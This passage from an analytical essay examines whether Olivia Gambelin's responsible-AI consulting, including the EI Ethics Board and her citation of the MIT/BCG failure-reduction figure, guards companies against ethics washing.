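Gambelin's Canvas may do better, because it covers a whole company and includes motivation and process. But the bank could write "quarterly prize" under "motivate" and leave the overdraft bonus alone. Worth and colleagues found that results depend on people with expertise and the authority to make decisions, and filling in a template doesn't give anyone that authority. After six months, someone could ask the bank to name a decision that came out differently, such as a delayed launch or a changed bonus. If the bank can't name one but still advertises its completed Canvas, it is ethics washing.

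Byford also asked about people who use the method with bad intentions, such as for manipulative design. Gambelin replied that manipulation is poor innovation, which works for a while and then crumbles. She pointed to Facebook, whose designers tried to keep people on the screen, and said the youngest generations no longer use it. The example is weak because Facebook still had about three billion monthly users at the time, and its sister service Instagram is popular with young people. Manipulation can still be profitable after most managers have left their jobs.

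Gambelin leaves bad actors to regulators and nonprofits. She told William Blair that she probably differs from many ethicists in accepting that she cannot reach everyone, including entrepreneurs who care only about short-term gains. That is a fair limit for a management book, but her method could still produce records that help a regulator, as good bookkeeping helps an auditor. If the bank kept its definitions, its reasons for changing them and the results of its release reviews, an investigator could check whether managers had overruled their own standards. With only a completed Canvas, the investigator would have a hard time telling the bank from a dishonest one with the same document.

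## Whether her consulting and business case avoid ethics washing

A company that only wants to look ethical could hire Gambelin, mention her firm in its annual report and ignore her advice. She has tried to set up her consulting to make this hard. She also argues that ethical AI makes companies more successful, which would give them a reason to follow the advice.

### The EI Ethics Board

In November 2022, Gambelin described the EI Ethics Board to 4TU.Ethics as the first product that Ethical Intelligence had really pushed onto the market. The firm looked at a client's technology, industry and country and matched the client with three experts from its network, usually a manager, a scientist or engineer, and someone who knew the client's industry. The client kept the same three people so that they could build enough trust to talk openly, and could call on the rest of the network when a new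 problem came up.

Most people in the network were academics or independent consultants. Applicants had two interviews, one to verify their skills and another to see how they solved problems. Gambelin wanted curious, nonjudgmental people because clients were often afraid of the subjects they had to discuss.

The interviewer asked how much effect such a board has and whether any company had misused it. Gambelin answered that the market was young and her clients wanted ethics, "so, this isn't like a PR stunt for them". She still recognised the risk. Her firm monitored clients closely, and a client's leaders had to work with the board every month or quarter. The board also designed protocols that the firm could check. She said these measures ensured there was no ethics washing. That is a strong claim, because she didn't describe any client failing a check or explain what would happen to one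 that did.

In a 2024 interview with AI Data & Analytics Network, *CEO Olivia Gambelin's Interview About Her Journey and Insights in Responsible AI*, Gambelin said that Ethical Intelligence had become a collective of practitioners and that she consulted under her own name. Her work had moved towards helping whole organisations adopt AI, and she only occasionally advised on individual projects. She did not mention the board, and it is unclear whether companies can still buy it.

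### Could the board stop a product?

Gambelin's safeguards matter only if the board could change what a client did. Strategic contingency theory, which organisation researchers developed in the early 1970s, explains why some departments have that kind of power. A department has power if it handles an uncertainty that other departments face, would be hard to replace, and does work the others depend on so heavily that closing it would soon disrupt the business.

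A bank's fraud team meets all three conditions. Nobody knows in advance which payments are fraudulent, few other people at the bank can identify them, and without the team the bank would have to hold up payments or lose money on them. If a company could close its ethics office without anyone noticing the next working day, the office has very little power, however thoughtful its members are.

The EI Ethics Board does reasonably well on the first two conditions. Clients are uncertain about how regulators and the public will react to their products. Gambelin told Byford that only "a handful" of consultants know what they are doing in this field, which would make her experts hard to replace if she is right. But the experts worked outside the client's company, and she did not say that a product needed their approval, so a client could probably have ignored them and still launched on time.

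Suppose an insurer asks the experts on its board about a model that selects claims to investigate. They find that it flags far too many claims from poorer districts and recommend a three-month delay, but the head of claims launches it anyway. The experts could complain at their next meeting with the insurer's leaders, and Ethical Intelligence could find that the insurer had broken its protocol. Gambelin did not say whether her firm would then drop the client, tell anyone outside, or continue as before.

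She also left out whether the experts could demand documents or saw only what the client chose to show them, whether a client could have an expert replaced, and whether the experts could speak publicly. Ethical Intelligence picked the experts, which is better than letting the client pick its own critics. But the client was Ethical Intelligence's customer and could presumably leave. Google's ATEAC also had outside members, quarterly meetings and no veto. The EI board's main advantages over it were written protocols and required contact with senior managers.

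A company that takes private advice from a weak board without advertising it has misled nobody, so having a weak board is not enough to make a client guilty of ethics washing. The risk of ethics washing would begin if the insurer publicized the board, for example by putting the experts' photographs on its website. Even a board with a veto could make a company look more responsible than it is if the company sent it the easy cases and kept the most profitable products out of its review.

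### Neutrality and bravery

Gambelin called outside consultants "a neutral party" in her 2024 conversation with Byford. They aren't competing for a promotion or a bigger budget, she said, so their main motive is to see the company do AI well. She is right about office politics, but consultants also want clients to renew their contracts and recommend them to others. They may risk more than an employee does by annoying a vice-president, because they could lose the whole account rather than a promotion.

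The academics in her network may be in a better position, since a salaried professor can afford to lose a client. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they inspect, but the law requires many of those audits, and auditors follow professional standards on what to look for and sign an opinion that investors can read. Gambelin described nothing comparable for the EI board.

Gambelin knows that saying no is difficult. Her paper *Brave* (2020) offers a preliminary definition of the AI ethicist's job. Wright's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Brave*, explains that an ethicist may be the only person in the room who objects to a profitable product, and may become a scapegoat if the company does not launch it. The ethicist also has to understand why people make bad decisions. When IBM released biased facial recognition technology, for example, its staff may have lacked information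 or felt pressure to release it.

Gambelin said in Analytics India Magazine's *You Got To Have A Strong Backbone To Be In This Career* that bravery was a common theme in her conversations with other AI ethicists. She said an excellent charter is no use if the ethicist who wrote it doesn't dare to speak in the meeting. Sometimes the ethicist has to give a "hard no". But Gambelin starts most meetings by telling people that they are not bad people, because they stop listening if they feel accused.

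This seems to describe the job accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with her claim of neutrality. The job would take less courage if the ethicist had nothing to lose. It would also take less if the ethicist had the authority to stop a launch, because the others would then have to do the persuading.

Research suggests that employees often lack authority. Ruster's 2025 literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, describes work by Widder and colleagues on software engineers who could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. Many did not act because they needed the money, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or depended on the job for a visa. Wright suggests that a company have several ethicists instead of one. The EI board's three experts had one another for support, although they could all lose the same client.

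Another difficulty is that hiring an ethics board is voluntary. A company that expects a bad verdict from a board has good reason not to hire one, so the companies that most need the advice are the least likely to buy it. Gambelin's remark that her clients wanted ethics is consistent with this.

By 2024, some of her clients had a more mixed motive. She told Byford that they worked in highly sensitive markets and felt they could not "end up in the news" for getting AI wrong. That fear can lead to good work, because preventing mistakes is the surest way to avoid a scandal. It can also lead a company to hide its mistakes, and hiring a respected ethicist would make its assurances more believable.

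### What studies of ethics programmes have found

Companies were writing ethics codes long before they used AI. Ruster cites research by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) on the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. Most had adopted inexpensive measures such as policies and codes, but varied greatly in how far they put these into practice. The researchers concluded that an ethics programme depends on support from a company's other systems and its informal habits. Ruster finds much the same with AI, and cites Bughin's 2024 finding that large global firms rarely put responsible AI into practice extensively.

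Ruster identifies four common barriers:

- Developers think of technology as neutral, so they do not feel responsible for how others use it.
- People who notice a problem lack the power to fix it.
- So many people work on a system that each can assume the problem is somebody else's job.
- The company's culture does not support the work.

Technical tools, such as software that measures bias, do little about most of these. This supports Gambelin's advice to look at people and processes first, but it does not show that her own remedies work. Ruster quotes Morley and colleagues (2021), who saw little evidence so far that tools for turning principles into practice made algorithmic systems easier to govern.

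Morley and colleagues proposed "ethics-as-a-service", which is similar to the EI board. An independent board with members from several disciplines supplies an ethical code, a design process and regular audits, and the company's own developers adapt these to their product. Kogan Page, Gambelin's publisher, uses the same phrase for what Ethical Intelligence sells. Gambelin has described the audits least. She said her firm could check a client's protocols, but did not say how often it did so or who saw the results.

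Gambelin told AI Data & Analytics Network that one client's employees felt more confident in their work, another client saved time on governance, and a third avoided a lawsuit because someone caught a fault in the data early. The third example is the most interesting because someone found a specific problem and the company apparently acted on it. But Gambelin named no clients and gave no figures. The employees' greater confidence could even be a bad sign if the product was no safer than before.

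A company could test her method fairly cheaply by introducing it to half of its product teams a year before the others. It could then compare how many launches each group delayed or changed, and how many complaints followed. Until someone does this, the case for her method rests on its plausibility and her own account of her clients.

### The 28 per cent figure

Gambelin cites a figure for the benefits of responsible AI in general. She told William Blair in 2024 that a report by MIT and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) "last year" had found that companies practising responsible AI reduce their risk of AI failure by 28 per cent, a figure she said she quotes all the time.

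Her figure probably comes from *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), a report that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG published together. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, by Mills, Singer and colleagues, summarises the same research and gives the reduction as "nearly 30%". The two organisations published another report in 2023, but BCG (2023) presented it as a study of the AI tools that companies buy from others, which accounted for 55 per cent of reported failures.

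For the 2022 report, the researchers surveyed more than 1,000 managers. CIO Dive notes that their companies had annual revenues of at least $100 million. An algorithm sorted the companies into three groups according to how widely they had introduced responsible AI and how much it covered. The most advanced group, which the researchers called Leaders, made up 16 per cent of the sample. The researchers treated a company's use of AI as mature if its manager reported AI across most of the business or many applications in some areas.

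The reduction Gambelin cites comes from a narrower comparison than her version suggests. Mills told CIO Dive that companies with mature AI and a leading responsible AI programme had 30 per cent fewer system failures than companies with mature AI alone. Mills and colleagues describe the reduction slightly differently, as the benefit of expanding responsible AI before expanding AI itself. Both descriptions concern companies with extensive programmes, so a firm that hires a consultant and runs a few workshops should not expect the same reduction.

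The survey also cannot show that the programmes caused the difference. Managers reported both their companies' programmes and their companies' failures, and nobody assigned the programmes at random. A well-run company may simply be better at both ethics and engineering. The survey could also understate the benefit, because a company with a good programme looks harder for failures and will find more of them.

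BCG had an interest in the result. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Sayed, 2022), a summary for the magazine's Middle East edition, states that BCG sponsored the research. Mills, one of the report's three authors, helps BCG's clients design responsible AI programmes. This doesn't prove the finding wrong, but a consultant quoting another consultancy's figures is not independent evidence that consulting works.

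Gambelin then compared the reduction with an overall AI failure rate of 86 to 93 per cent, for which she gave no source. Rates that high usually count projects that never reach production or never pay off. Renieris and colleagues instead counted failures ranging from technical lapses to harm to the public, and nearly a quarter of the managers reported that their company had experienced one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* gives a figure of 70 per cent from the same research programme without explaining the difference. Whichever figure is right, Gambelin can't apply the reduction to her failure rate, because the two measure different things. Even if she could, a rate of 90 per cent would fall only to about 65 per cent, and most projects would still fail.

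Another result in the survey is more relevant to ethics washing. BCG (2022) reported that companies that treat responsible AI as a box-ticking exercise are more likely than Leaders to have AI failures. Gambelin would predict this, but it too is only a correlation. The two groups may also overlap, since only 61 per cent of Leaders disagreed that responsible AI was a box-ticking exercise.

### When ethics costs money

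Gambelin said in her Analytics India Magazine interview that "good ethics means good business". She argued that a company doing only what the law requires will not earn its customers' trust, which it needs to survive. She went further with William Blair, saying that a values-driven approach "always results in stronger technology", as well as stronger products and companies.

"Always" is too strong, because MIT Sloan reported that only 41 per cent of Leaders had seen a measurable business benefit. That was still far more than the 14 per cent among companies that had invested less. Some of the other Leaders may see a benefit later, and others may have benefited in ways they could not measure, such as by avoiding a scandal.

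The business case is useful with managers who assume that ethics only slows them down, but much less so when the harmful product is the profitable one. Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica told MIT Sloan Management Review that even a mature programme does not guarantee that a company will act properly, especially when a failure is "beneficial for the business model". Benjamins, one of 20 experts on a panel, still agreed with the majority that mature programmes reduce failures.

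Gambelin's advice for such cases is to tell the board that the company may profit in the short term but that the product will destroy it in the long term. This is sometimes true, but companies have sold harmful products for decades without collapsing, and directors will stop believing an ethicist who keeps predicting collapses that don't happen. She would sometimes have to say that the company should not sell a product even though it will make money.

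A client that claims to take ethics seriously should be able to name something legal and profitable that it gave up because of its values. If it has no example after several years, it has followed its values only when doing so didn't reduce its profits.

### The law as a baseline

Gambelin sees law as the minimum and ethics as what a company should do beyond it. She told William Blair that ethics deals with questions that do not yet have clear answers, and that once people find a clear answer, it moves into regulation. She gave Analytics India Magazine the example of Facebook's targeted advertising, which she considered legal but in some cases ethically wrong. She told AI Data & Analytics Network that some companies were making a mistake by putting off responsible AI until the European Union's AI Act specified what they had to do.

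Her account of how ethics becomes law is too simple, since companies lobby against rules even when the ethical answer is clear. Still, a company should not wait for a law before fixing a product it knows is harmful. Law and ethics also depend on each other more than her two-level picture suggests. An ethicist who warns of a fine has a better chance of stopping a launch than one who can appeal only to the company's values, because the company needs to avoid the fine whether or not it agrees with the ethicist.

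Outside checks are becoming less voluntary. Gambelin told Byford that the AI Act had created a market for governance work well beyond Europe, because so many companies eventually deal with European customers. In the United States, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to have annual independent audits from 2028. Mandatory audits can reach the worst companies, which never ask for one. But the Illinois requirement covers only the largest developers, so an insurer that buys a claims model would still decide whether to hire an ethics board and whether to listen to it.
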